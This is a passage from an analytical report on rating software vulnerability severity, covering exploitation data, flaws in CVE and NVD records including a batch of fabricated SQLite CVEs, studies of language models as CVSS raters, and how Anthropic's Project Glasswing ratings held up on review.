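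Garrity says this is close to the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities in the same six months, and sees no evidence in the data that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited. But the two rates measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list divided by the number of CVE records published in the same period, and 148 of the 495 flaws added had been public for more than a year. The 1.3% is the share of a particular group of AI-found flaws that appear on the list, and some of those had been public for only a few months at most. The median flaw added to the list in that period had been public for 80 days before anyone recorded an attack, so the AI figure will probably rise. It also rests on only 14 matches, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%.

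VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) ends by inviting readers to try the company's products, which are marketed as a way to tell which vulnerabilities matter and which can wait. A finding that attackers ignore 99% of flaws supports that pitch. But a company that advertises how much exploitation it detects has little reason to undercount it, so the count of 14 is unlikely to be deliberately low. The report's broader conclusion, that AI vulnerability discovery has been "overhyped", goes further than six months of data can support.

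### Is exploitation the better yardstick?

The case for rating flaws by exploitation and urgency is that severity scores flag far more of them than attackers exploit. Empirical Security says a policy of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more can cover over half of all published vulnerabilities. Mell and Spring cite research in which attackers had exploited only about 5% of vulnerabilities, while companies fixed about 16% a month. Companies could therefore fix the dangerous ones if they knew which they were. The number of severe flaws is also growing. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 High and Critical CVE records from notable organizations in July 2026, five times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When CISA tried its new rule on one large agency's systems, only 1% of cases needed fixing within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the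 next upgrade.

These are good reasons for an administrator to use exploitation data when choosing what to patch, but weaker reasons for a lab to use it when rating its findings, because EPSS and KEV both require a CVE record. In August 2026, for example, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web. According to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced, they confirmed within two days that it let an attacker without an account run code on sites built with Drupal or WordPress. The public learned of the flaw on October 21, nine weeks after its discovery. Until then, EPSS could not score it, and only a severity rating was available.

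This gap affects most of what labs find. VulnCheck could match published CVE records to only 126 of the 23,019 findings that Anthropic had reported, so its exploitation figures don't cover the other 99%. Even flaws with a public advisory can lack a CVE record, and Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 of these on October 5, 2026.

Forecasts of exploitation come too late for some flaws. Of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in early 2026, 23% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record appeared. A low exploitation rate can also mean that people fixed the flaws in time. If a lab reports a severe flaw privately and everyone installs the fix before criminals learn of it, the flaw never enters KEV despite its severity.

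Past exploitation rates may also be a poor guide if AI makes exploits easier to write. Many flaws may have escaped attack because they weren't worth the days or weeks a skilled person needed to write an exploit. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argued in August 2026 that this protection is disappearing. Open-source maintainers often discuss a fix in public before they release it, and he thinks AI agents can now work out the flaw from these discussions. Willison quotes him as saying that, about ten minutes after one patch went up for discussion, his website received requests that tried to reach files outside the permitted folder. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that his own agents found the exploit from a rough idea of the problem.

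The timing of the requests is weak evidence because automated scanners constantly send similar ones to websites. His own test is stronger because it shows that a vague description can be enough, although it involved a single flaw and someone who knew the software well. Other maintainers have reached similar conclusions. In an April 2026 discussion on a security mailing list, one participant argued that anyone who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer, so maintainers should treat flaws found by AI as already public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) replied that he was increasingly doing so.

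The available data don't yet show a surge in attacks. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. These figures end in June, before Madhavapeddy's experience and before the PHP flaw became public. EPSS's developers can retrain it on new attacks, but only after those attacks have happened. Published exploit code, one of its most useful predictors, may also become less informative if attackers can have an agent write the code privately.

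Exploitation data are better for deciding what to patch today than for judging how severe a new finding is. SSVC is the most useful of the three to a lab with an unpublished flaw, because its questions about automation and technical impact can be answered without a CVE record or history of attacks. A lab that has built a working exploit can often answer both from its own tests. The lab can report only whether it has seen any evidence of exploitation, and a lack of evidence for a flaw it found last week is a poor guide to whether attackers will exploit it next month.

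## CVE records: false entries, missing scores and what counts of them show

EPSS, KEV and most published counts of severe flaws depend on CVE records. A CNA can issue a CVE record with little checking, and the record's severity score now usually comes from a single organization.

### What it takes to get a CVE record

Paperboat had a foundation to act as its CNA. Many programs have no CNA, so anyone who finds a flaw in one of them can apply to a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, the American nonprofit that also administers the CVE Program. MITRE asks applicants to name the affected product, categorize the flaw and declare a good-faith belief that it is real and new. Before publishing a record, MITRE assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence of the flaw and whether its essential details are public. It often omits a severity score because scoring somebody else's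 software takes a lot of work.

The CVE Program sets the same standard of reasonable evidence for every CNA. A CNA that still can't decide after an honest effort should issue a number anyway, so that people can refer to the problem. CNAs should normally try to notify the software's supplier, but a CNA of last resort may skip this step if the supplier isn't a CNA. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, writes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that most CNAs handling other people's code work on the "honor system". They trust applicants to have verified their claims, because they often lack the money or equipment to check.

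A CVE record shows that somebody reported a flaw and a CNA accepted the report. It is stronger evidence that the flaw is real when the CNA is the supplier, which knows the code and has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

### What the NVD still scores

Under its April 2026 policy, NIST routinely scores a CVE record only if the record belongs to one of the three priority groups and has no score from its CNA. For any other record, someone has to e-mail NIST to request a score, which NIST will provide if it has the resources. NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page showed no change to this policy as of early December.

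NIST labels records outside the priority groups "Not Scheduled", and it also gave that label to its backlog of records from before March 2026. According to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*, the backlog had grown from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. After the relabeling, the official waiting list fell from over 32,000 records to just over 3,000, as jericho.blog's *nvd gives up* (2026) points out. NIST had not analyzed the other 29,000 or so and no longer planned to.

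Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted 13,441 CVE records published in the first two months of the new policy. NIST had analyzed 6,759 of them but given only 2,645, about 20% of the total, a CVSS vector. Bos's company sells the missing data, so it has an interest in showing a gap, but another count also shows low coverage. Poleg, in *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, puts the NVD's coverage at over 90% of new records in early 2024 and about an eighth by mid-2026. Poleg attributes the drop to the number of records tripling while the NVD kept scoring at a steady pace. That would have cut coverage only to about 30%, so the NVD must also be scoring fewer records, as its new policy intends.

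The change makes the NVD's labels easy to misread. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that people may assume the NVD agrees with a CNA's score if it has analyzed the record and published no score of its own. In Bos's data, about 4,100 records had a NIST analysis but no NIST score. Under the new policy, NIST may never have worked out a score for such a record, so a missing score is not evidence that it agrees with the CNA.

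The NVD has also miscalculated scores from correct metric values. In April 2026, NIST discovered that a calculation error had affected the CVSS version 4.0 scores of about 4,500 records, 19% of all records with such a score. Nearly all the wrong scores were too high, and fewer than 30 were too low. NIST scheduled the corrections for April 28.

### The invented SQLite flaws

SQLite is a small database engine that developers build into phones, browsers and many other products. In late July 2026, a newly created GitHub repository published 55 security advisories, many of them about SQLite, and some already had public CVE records. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reported on July 30 that 54 of the 55 described flaws that did not exist. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified the details in its record.

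Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, examined six of the SQLite records. Three had Critical scores of 9.8, 9.8 and 9.1, and three had High scores of 8.8, 7.5 and 7.5. He compared each description with SQLite's source code, then ran the supplied attack on the official release with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. Some were valid database queries that ran normally, while others failed before they reached the supposedly faulty code.

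The descriptions also contradicted the source code. One placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added two years after the supposedly affected version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. According to a third, a new release fixed the flaw, but the file in question had not changed in that release. Berger believes a language model wrote the advisories. A detector for AI-generated text gave the same result, but such detectors are unreliable, and the invented functions and line numbers are better evidence.

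Several organizations could have caught the problem. The CVE records linked to the advisories in the same repository, so the person making the claims had also written the evidence for them. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026), the creator of SQLite says that MITRE never contacted the project. One participant in that discussion thought the rules required MITRE to do so, but the rules allow a CNA of last resort to skip this step. One record listed its vendor and product as "n/a", even though every CVE record must identify an affected product. A simple automated check could have caught that without requiring any knowledge of SQLite.

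Scoring the claims made them more credible but didn't test whether they were true. According to Berger, the NVD quickly marked the flaws as critical and CISA agreed. The software company Red Hat gave one of them a 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 by the next day, which is still High, even though the flaw didn't exist. CVSS does little to prevent this because its scores are calculated on the assumption that the description is true. Even the lowest setting of the optional Report Confidence metric would only reduce a 9.8 to 9.1, which is still Critical.

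Outsiders checked the records instead. Security analysts began writing to Hipp on July 29, and the Linux company SUSE told him that it had run many of the records through Anthropic's model Claude, which classified them as fabricated. Coopersmith reported that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch by July 31. If so, it may also have rejected the record of the one real bug. NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains that rejected records stay on the CVE list, marked as rejected so that people know to ignore them.

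The false records were public for only a few days, but SQLite is famous and several companies had reason to check them. Invented flaws in a less popular program could stay public much longer. Hipp complains that MITRE accepts records without validation but demands a lot of validation before removing one, and says MITRE acted on this batch because of pressure from others. SQLite could become a CNA to control its own records, but he has ruled that out as too much bureaucracy.

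Press coverage also slightly inflated the flaws' severity. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes all six SQLite flaws as critical, although three were scored only High.

### How far scores from different sources diverge

Most records now have a score from only one organization, so it matters how much scores depend on who assigns them. Zhang and colleagues collected 191,009 CVE records with CVSS 3.1 scores, up to January 2025. Both the NVD and a CNA had scored 44,180 of them. The two scores differed in 61% of the 43,997 records included in the main analysis.

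The study also compared the individual answers behind the scores. For 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), the typical record differed from the NVD's version on at least one of the eight metrics. For VulDB, the typical difference was three metrics. Counting every record without an NVD score as agreement, as someone downloading the data might, lowered the 73% figure to 48%, even though no answers had changed. NIST's new policy will make the sources look more consistent in the same way, because it will produce fewer second scores that could disagree.

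The odds that CNA and NVD scores disagreed were about eight times higher when the CNA published first than when the NVD did, although this effect was weaker for vendors. This may be because many CNAs adopt an existing NVD score, in which case some of the agreement in the data is just copying.

Organizations also rate flaws differently even when their records look alike. The researchers grouped Microsoft records that had the same description, type of flaw and affected product. Microsoft's ratings differed within 75 of the 159 groups, and the NVD's differed within 62. Cisco was more consistent, with differences in 4 of 41 groups, compared with 9 of the same groups for the NVD. CNAs often write descriptions from templates, so different flaws can end up with identical text, and the differences in scores may be valid. But outsiders can't tell from the records why one flaw scored higher than another.

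These differences affect research that uses the scores as data. Many researchers train models to predict severity from a flaw's description. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on one organization's scores could lose up to 40% of its accuracy on another's. Such a model may be learning how cautious that organization is instead of how severe flaws are. Historical comparisons have the same problem. In a ten-year dataset, the earlier scores come mostly from the NVD and the 2026 scores mostly from the CNAs, so an apparent change in severity could reflect only a change of rater.

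The researchers found less disagreement and better descriptions from 2025 onwards, but a lab that cites a score should still say who gave it.

### Does a rise in CVE records show what AI can do?

Epoch AI counts High and Critical records from 21 well-known organizations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. It counted more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and even more in July. The timing suggests that AI caused the rise, but other explanations are possible.

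The existing growth in CVE records can't explain a jump to 3.5 times the previous high within a few months. The growth NIST reported between 2020 and 2025 averages about 29% a year, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. False records like those about SQLite can't explain much of the jump either, because Epoch chose its 21 organizations to avoid unreliable submissions.

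Epoch takes its data from the CVE list, not the NVD, so NIST's change of policy probably had little direct effect. Raters might also have become more generous with high scores, but Poleg found that High and Critical flaws have stayed at around half of those the NVD rates. That suggests a real increase in reported flaws rather than a shift in labels, although the NVD now rates only a small and unrepresentative share.

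The most plausible alternative is that people are looking harder for bugs. Epoch says easier discovery is "almost certainly" responsible for some of the rise, but that greater interest in finding bugs may also have contributed. jericho.blog's *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026) lists Glasswing's launch partners, and at least eight of the 21 organizations make products or run projects that those partners cover. Comparing the partners' records with those of the other organizations would show whether the rise was concentrated among companies with early access. But because the partners got a stronger model and a reason to search their own code at the same time, the comparison wouldn't separate the model's ability from the extra effort.

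Records that labs have publicly claimed account for only a small part of the increase. Anthropic's disclosure program had produced 230 CVE records by November, less than a tenth of the roughly 2,500 that Epoch counted in July alone. Many of the 230 are for projects outside Epoch's list. The rest must have come from other finders, including companies that used AI on their own products without saying so in the record.

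A surge may also be temporary. Voss, citing SQLite's release notes, describes a "huge rush" of AI-aided bug reports after April 2026, followed by three releases of fixes. These bugs were real, unlike the invented ones that arrived during the same period. By August the reports were fewer and increasingly insignificant. The models had probably found much of what they could in code accumulated over many years. If the same happens elsewhere, the number of CVE records could fall while models continue to improve.

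Epoch's figures are therefore good evidence that the discovery of serious flaws sped up in 2026 and that AI contributed, but they are a poor measure of how capable any particular model is.

### Why counts can also be too low

In April 2026, VulnCheck could tie only one CVE record to Project Glasswing, although Anthropic was already writing about thousands of severe flaws. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 230 CVE records on its disclosure dashboard. The two counts are not directly comparable, because VulnCheck was looking for public records with a visible link to Glasswing, while the dashboard covers open-source flaws found by any Claude model since November 2025. Neither count would include a flaw that a Glasswing partner found in its own closed-source product and published without mentioning the model.

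The 230 also includes CVE numbers that CNAs have issued but not yet made public. The dashboard showed details of only about 95. The others belong to flaws still in their disclosure period or to records the CNA has yet to publish. A number doesn't appear in the NVD until the CNA publishes its record, so an outside researcher who searched there for Anthropic's CVE records in November would have missed more than half of them.

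Most findings are even further from publication. By November 2, Anthropic's models had proposed 37,966 candidates, and the company had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers. It describes human triage as the slowest step. Maintainers then need time to write a fix, and as far as Anthropic knew, they had patched 629 of the flaws. A CVE record normally comes out around the time of public disclosure, so Anthropic could have made thousands of discoveries and still had only one record in April. Most of those discoveries could also have been minor or false, so the low count didn't support Anthropic's claim either.

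Some real flaws will never get a CVE record. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some have released a fix without one. Others use GitHub's advisory system, which had issued 503 identifiers for the program's findings, more than twice the number of CVE records. Adding the two figures could count some flaws twice, because one finding can have both kinds of identifier. At least four findings on the dashboard have two CVE records each. One of them combined two separate weaknesses in the FreeBSD operating system, so two records may be correct, but anyone counting CVE records would count that finding as two discoveries.

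## Language models as severity raters

Labs and companies increasingly let a language model propose the first severity rating for a flaw, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. Most studies of such ratings report how often the model is right, but the direction of its errors matters just as much. Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of flaws, while a consistent upward bias inflates every total and pushes minor flaws ahead of serious ones. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues published a study that measured both the accuracy of a model's ratings and the direction of its errors.

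### How eight models rated 240 bug reports

The researchers took 240 reports from Huntr and treated the CVSS vectors that vendors and finders had agreed on as the correct answers. The finders' reports were long and included steps for reproducing the flaw and a statement of its impact. The eight models ranged from Mistral-7B, which a company can run on its own computers, to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts asked only for a score, while others told the model to work through the metrics step by step. Each kind also had a version with a worked example, which the paper calls few-shot prompting. In all, the researchers tested 30 combinations of model and prompt.

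The best combinations rated severity correctly for 49.58% of the 240 reports, compared with 42.92% for a simple program that counts words and phrases and 39.17% for always answering Medium. The margin of error is about six points either way, so the language models' lead over word counting is modest. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised one small model to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, which inflates that result.

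Depending on the combination, the models scored between 45.4% and 91.0% of the reports too high. A score counted as too high if it exceeded the agreed one by even a tenth of a point, but many errors were large. The smallest average error was 1.58 points, and every combination was off by more than three points on at least 14.6% of reports. The upward bias was common, but one combination scored 47.9% of reports too low, about as many as it scored too high.

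The bias toward overrating was clearest for minor flaws. Of the 240 reports, 25 had an agreed rating of Low, and with few-shot prompting no model rated more than one of them Low. Seven of the eight models rated too many reports High. Models could also underrate the most severe flaws. Qwen2.5-7B rated only two reports Critical, although 43 had that agreed rating.

A few errors were arithmetic mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model each produced a vector that scores 10.0 but reported 9.8. A lab can avoid such mistakes by having the model answer the eight questions and using ordinary software to calculate the score.

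### Three confusions behind the high scores

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng and colleagues read the models' reasoning on four of the reports and tried an example from the CVSS specification. They identified three confusions.

The models often rated possible harm as if the report had shown it. One flaw let attackers overwrite files, and the reporter added that they could, for instance, plant their own login keys. The agreed vector has None for Confidentiality because the flaw itself reveals no data, but every model that gave a usable answer chose High. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, overwriting files lets an attacker run code, which then lets the attacker read data. That chain is realistic on many servers, but the report did not show that it would work on this one.

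The models also treated great harm as a sign that an attack had crossed an authorization boundary. In one of the specification's examples, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. Scope is Unchanged because Word and the files it opens are under the same authority, but all eight models answered Changed. The professionals surveyed by Wunder and colleagues also disagreed about Scope.

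Models can also get Scope wrong in the opposite direction. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, tested three general-purpose models on cross-site scripting flaws in which the website stores the malicious script. The correct answer is Changed. The best model chose it for 11 of 72 flaws without examples and for 59 with them. The Scope errors look more like a poor grasp of the rule than a preference for the more severe answer.

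In the remaining confusion, the models assumed the worst case when information was missing. Some reports describe a flaw in a software library without saying whether data from the internet ever reaches the faulty function, so Attack Vector could be Network or Local. The models often described a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher severity. GPT-4o even described this as being cautious. Feng and colleagues count this as an error, although NVD analysts also assume the worst case. The greater danger is that readers may mistake the assumption for something the rater established.

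There is less evidence for these explanations than for the bias itself, because nobody has counted how often each confusion occurs across the 240 reports. The first explanation has some independent support. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), models rated early, informal reports of flaws. The paper lists a similar mistake among the common errors, in which models inferred a loss of confidentiality from the words "code execution" when the report showed no leak.

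### Why a Low rating is harder to support

A Low rating is right only if the flaw doesn't allow a worse attack. Suppose someone reports that a Paperboat administrator can read the names of a few hidden folders. That flaw would score 2.7 (Low) only if it never exposes the files themselves and ordinary users can't trigger it. The person who found the flaw has little reason to investigate either point, and a model given only the report cannot check them.

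Low ratings are also rare in the data that models learn from. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) describes a small model trained on CVE descriptions from 2022 and 2023 and tested on 36,325 from 2024. Less than 2% of the training examples were Low, and the model recognized only 11.4% of the Low flaws in the test. A simpler word-counting program recognized 6.2%, but 19.2% when rare ratings were given more weight in training. So missing evidence is probably only part of the reason models miss Low flaws.

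Training data and the type of report may also affect the direction of the errors. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on ordinary bug reports for the programming tool Eclipse. A fine-tuned Llama 3 missed 64% of the Critical reports, and most of the models' misses were one level too low. The reports did not describe security flaws, but the result is a reason to measure a model's bias on the kind of report it will rate.

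### Separating facts from claims

If the wording of a report causes some of the errors, a better format might prevent them. Feng and colleagues designed a form with separate fields for what the attacker gains and what the demonstration actually did. It also records the preconditions, who controls the input, and whose permissions the software runs with. It quotes the reporter's further claims in a field that doesn't count towards the score, and another field lists what is still unknown about each metric. The form contains no exploit code, which makes it somewhat safer to share.

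The form was tried on only four reports, and a model filled it in. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 then rated both the original reports and the structured versions. Only Opus had the CVSS specification and a tool for running calculations, so any differences between the two models' ratings could have come from the models themselves or from these resources.

The best result was for the missing password check that Huntr had scored 8.1 and the NVD 3.5. Opus scored it 6.1 from the original report, reasoning that an attacker could change the e-mail address, reset the password and take over the account. It gave a score of 4.2 from the structured version because it rated the damage lower, though it still mentioned a takeover. Both scores are Medium. The score also depended on small details of wording. An earlier version of the form stated outright that the reporter had not claimed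 a takeover, and the score fell to 2.4, which is Low.

With or without the form, both models marked Attack Vector as undetermined for all three reports about software libraries. When giving its best guess, Opus chose Network for one library and Local for another. The form also lowered Opus's score for the latter from 9.8 to 7.8, further from the published scores of 9.4 and 9.8. Haiku took the emphasis on evidence too far when rating the file-overwriting flaw. It counted only the new file that the demonstration had created and gave a score of 4.0. CVSS doesn't specify exactly how far along a chain of consequences a rater should go, so a form that discourages inflated scores can lead raters to score too low.

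A form doesn't stop people from choosing their words to influence the score either. Feng and colleagues point out that a reporter whose reward depends on severity would know which field to exaggerate. Vendors can do the reverse, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) warn in *VLAI* that leaving out a phrase such as "remote code execution" could lower their model's rating. Good writing is no longer much of a safeguard because, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), anyone can now generate the kind of clear, well-organized report that used to suggest careful analysis.

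### How far the results apply

Feng and colleagues ran their main test on models much weaker than the best available by late 2026. The researchers doubt that newer models would remove the problem, because accuracy in the test did not rise with capability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly worse than GPT-4o. But a comparison among older models is weak evidence about current ones. In the four-report trial, Opus made no arithmetic errors, and a current frontier model also got the Word example right, though it may have memorized the answer from the specification. The researchers plan a full test of frontier models when they have the money.

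The correct answers are also open to dispute. Huntr and the NVD disagreed on three of the four reports in the trial, so some of the model ratings counted as errors may be reasonable. Without several independent ratings of each report, nobody can tell how much of the 50% error rate comes from real mistakes.

### Why short descriptions give better results

Studies that use the short descriptions in CVE records report much higher accuracy. VLAI is a model that rates vulnerabilities for a public search service run by Luxembourg's computer incident response center. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that it matched the published severity level for 82.8% of its test records. It also matched the severity level for about 85% of a set of flaws that had no official score when it rated them.

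Short descriptions are easier to rate partly because someone has usually confirmed the flaw and removed the speculation before publishing them. The way researchers divide their data also affects measured accuracy. Dixit and colleagues note that VLAI's training and test records came from a random split. Many CVE descriptions are nearly identical, so a random split can put almost the same text in both sets. Dixit and colleagues' own model, tested only on flaws published after its training data, got 69.9% of severity levels right.

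The model still overestimated severity, by 0.33 points on average. It rated 7,568 flaws Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and fewer than half of its Critical ratings matched the NVD's. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy consider slight overestimates preferable in security, which makes sense for an early warning service. But a lab that used such a model to count severe flaws would publish an inflated total.

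Some high accuracy figures are averages across individual CVSS metrics and don't measure how often a model gets the whole vector right. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on more than 31,000 CVE descriptions. GPT-5 did best, averaging 79% accuracy per metric, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common answer. If errors on the eight metrics were independent, GPT-5 would get the whole vector right only about 15% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together.

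The six models also shared many errors. All of them got Availability wrong for 28.7% of the flaws, and combining their answers raised average accuracy by only about one point over GPT-5 alone. A lab that asks a second model to confirm a rating may therefore get the same mistake twice. Including the CVE number in the prompt improved the results a lot, but only because the models could recall the published scores, which don't exist for a newly discovered flaw.

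### Asking for evidence behind each answer

*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies and advises analysts to use models to gather evidence instead of letting them score flaws on their own. Several newer systems build this approach into the rating process.

Pan and colleagues trained a small model to quote clues from a report and explain its reasoning before it answers each CVSS question. They tested it on early reports from GitHub, using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. For severity levels the model scored 0.672, compared with 0.587 for the best earlier method and between 0.405 and 0.572 for three general-purpose models. A version trained to answer without explaining scored 0.566. Telling the general-purpose models to reason first did not help, and it made their answers slightly worse when the prompt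 included examples. Training on worked explanations seems to have mattered more than asking for evidence.

Another approach is to filter out sentences unrelated to security before scoring. Ma and colleagues do this, then divide the eight metrics between a language model and a small trained classifier. Their system's average error was 0.72 points, against 1.3 to 1.7 points for five language models working alone. Without the filter, the error rose to 0.96.

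*CoSA* looks for evidence in the source code. In one example, a flaw in an image decoder looks local because the faulty function only processes data already in memory. But the code that calls it has a setting for secure web connections, which suggests the images can come from the internet. CoSA got 47.2% of severity levels right, while Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly, got 33.3%. On Attack Vector, however, CoSA did worse than a simpler model that saw only the faulty function, so extra context doesn't always help. Labs can go further than any of these systems when their models have the source code and can run an attack to see which preconditions it needs.

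Written evidence also gives a human reviewer something to check. Pan and colleagues had eight security practitioners review their model's 320 answers for 40 flaws. Judged by the NVD's values, 36 answers were wrong, and the practitioners corrected 12 of them. For 18 of the 24 they missed, the public information didn't settle the answer or the NVD's own value may have been wrong.

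## Anthropic's Project Glasswing: how the model's ratings held up

In Project Glasswing, Claude rated the severity of each flaw when it found it. Outside security firms rated some of the same flaws again, and maintainers later rated a smaller number. The comparisons published between April and November 2026 give very different impressions of how accurate Claude's ratings were, mostly because they cover different sets of flaws.

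### April: "thousands" of flaws and 198 reviews

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Glasswing on April 7. The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had found "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" in open-source and commercial software. They said they could not be certain of the ratings, but contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and chosen exactly the same rating as Claude for 89% of them and a rating within one level for 98%. If the remaining findings held up equally well, the researchers wrote, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more Critical vulnerabilities and thousands more High ones.

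A sample of 198 has a margin of error of about four points either way, which is small enough for this estimate, but only if the sample resembles the findings that nobody had reviewed. The sample was not random, because Anthropic was sending the most severe bugs to its contractors.

Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and Anthropic could describe only a few in detail. It was more cautious in those descriptions than in the total. One flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. In the H.264 video format, each frame is divided into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The number 65,535 in that table means the block belongs to no slice. An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that one of them is actually numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice, writes a few bytes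 outside the memory set aside for the task, and crashes.

This flaw had survived 16 years of automated testing and human review, so finding it was good evidence of the model's skill. But Carlini and colleagues said it was not a critical vulnerability, because an attacker would struggle to turn those few bytes into a working exploit. They also disclosed that Mythos Preview had failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines.

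Their wording about OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, is easier to misread. They called a 27-year-old bug the "most critical" one they had found there. It lets an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. A flaw that lets anyone crash a system remotely, but not read or change data, scores 7.5 in CVSS version 3.1, which is High rather than Critical.

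### May: how many severe ratings survived review

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of May 22, reported on a much larger review. Claude had produced 23,019 findings in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them High or Critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real and rated 1,094 High or Critical, which is 62.4% of the findings they checked. Of the rest, 165 were not valid, and 493 were real but less severe than Claude had rated them.

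The 89% figure from April and the 62.4% figure from May measure different things, so they don't show that Claude's ratings got worse over those six weeks. The April figure is the share of reports on which Claude and the contractors chose exactly the same level. The May figure is the share of High and Critical findings that were both real and still High or Critical after review. If a reviewer lowers a flaw from Critical to High, that counts against Claude only in the April figure, and a confirmed Medium rating counts in Claude's favour only there. The May figure also counts every false alarm as a failure.

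Without the 165 false alarms, the May figure measures only how well the ratings held up. Of the 1,587 real flaws, 1,094 (68.9%) kept a rating of High or Critical.

The May figure is still much lower than the April one. If both samples consisted of High or Critical ratings, it should be higher, because any such rating that the contractors matched exactly in April would also have passed the May test. The same rater could have produced both figures only if no more than about 35% of the April reports were rated High or Critical, and even then only if the contractors agreed with every other rating. That is unlikely, since Anthropic was sending them its most severe findings. The April reports were probably easier to rate, or had passed through some selection that the May findings had not.

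One flaw in the May update, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, had good support for its severe rating. Mythos Preview built an exploit that let an attacker forge the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. The attacker could then run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to a visitor. The attacker would still have to bring victims to the fake site, but would not need an account or password on their devices. wolfSSL's developers had already released a fix, and Anthropic could name the flaw (CVE-2026-5194), which its dashboard lists as critical. Anthropic says billions of devices use wolfSSL, which is a reason to fix the flaw quickly but doesn't affect its base score.

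### The projection of nearly 3,900 severe flaws

Anthropic used the May review to estimate how many severe flaws it had found in open-source software:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) = 6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

It described this as "nearly 3,900" and said the model was on track to have found that many even if it discovered nothing more. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 of them. The other 2,800 or so were projected from 4,450 unreviewed findings, on the assumption that reviewers would confirm the same share of these as they had of the findings already reviewed. If they confirmed half that share, the total would be about 2,500. If they confirmed none, it would be 1,094.

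Anthropic did not explain in the update how it chose the 1,752 reviewed findings. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), the software supply chain company Echo thinks they were unlikely to be a random sample and that the results may mainly show how good the best candidates were. Findings with a working exploit or a clear crash are quicker to check, so reviewers may well have checked them first. The bias could also run the other way, for example if reviewers started with well-defended programs in which few flaws do much damage.

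If reviewers had also checked 200 findings drawn at random from the 4,450, Anthropic could have estimated the share that were severe to within about seven percentage points, or roughly 300 flaws.

Anthropic's best-known figure, the more than 10,000 severe flaws that its partners found in their own software, is separate from this projection. Cloudflare, one of the partners, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them High or Critical. Anthropic did not say who rated the partners' flaws. The 62.4% can't be used to correct the partners' total, because companies checking their own code know more about it than Claude does and may have corrected the ratings before reporting them.

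Anthropic also estimated in the update that it had reported 530 High or Critical flaws to maintainers. This total combined ratings from maintainers or security firms, where they existed, with Claude's own ratings for bugs that Anthropic had sent without review. Maintainers had received 175 unreviewed bugs that Claude rated High or Critical, so up to a third of the 530 may have been rated only by Claude.

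### September: what maintainers made of the same flaws

Maintainers generally agreed with Claude's ratings less than the security firms did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore gave a High or Critical rating to at most 56% of the findings that Claude had rated High or Critical, and to fewer if they gave those ratings to any findings that Claude had rated lower.

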